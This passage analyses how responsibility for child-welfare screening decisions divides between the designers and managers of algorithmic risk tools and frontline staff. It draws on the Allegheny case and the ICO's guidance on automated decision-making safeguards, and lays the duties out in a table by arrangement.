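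Together, Elish and Albright describe an incentive to follow the tool, since doing so gives a person some protection from blame and departing from it leaves them exposed. A supervisor can therefore have full legal discretion and still have a strong personal reason not to use it. The pressure in Allegheny was not overwhelming, since staff often closed "mandatory" reports anyway.

An agency could make the incentives more even by asking supervisors for a short reason whether they accept or override a default. It could also promise to defend any override that the supervisor had explained and based on the file. Giving reasons takes staff time, and the promise may be hard to keep after a child dies.

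### Duties under each arrangement

None of these laws fully divides responsibility between designers and frontline staff. The division below combines their tests with the principle that people should answer for what they could have known and changed.

| Arrangement | Designers, including managers | Frontline staff |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-only decision | Find a legal basis; set the threshold and publish its error rates; tell people about the decision and how to contest it; answer for mistakes | Review contested cases afresh, with the power to change the result |
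| Joint decision | All of the above for cases the model settles; justify the rule for passing cases; check that staff do well on the cases they receive | Decide the passed cases on all the evidence; report patterns that suggest the rule is wrong |
| Human decision with machine input | Explain what the score covers; provide time and training; test whether staff catch wrong scores; monitor overrides and defaults | Read the file; weigh the score against other information; record the reasons for the decision |

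An agency can't pass responsibility for a machine-only decision to the person who handles complaints. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens during the decision, from human intervention, which is a review afterwards. The agency must offer a review, but doing so doesn't make the original decision a human one.

In a joint arrangement, when the software closes a report that the screener was never shown, managers should answer for it rather than the screener, because they chose which reports staff would never see.

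Responsibility is hardest to assign when a person decides every case. A screener who closes a report without opening a file they had time to read is at fault, whatever the score was. If the model gave too little weight to an earlier injury and nothing on the screen revealed this, the designers are responsible for the misleading score, but the screener is still responsible if they ignored a clear warning from the caller. Managers who give staff too little time to read the files can't blame a screener for relying on the score.
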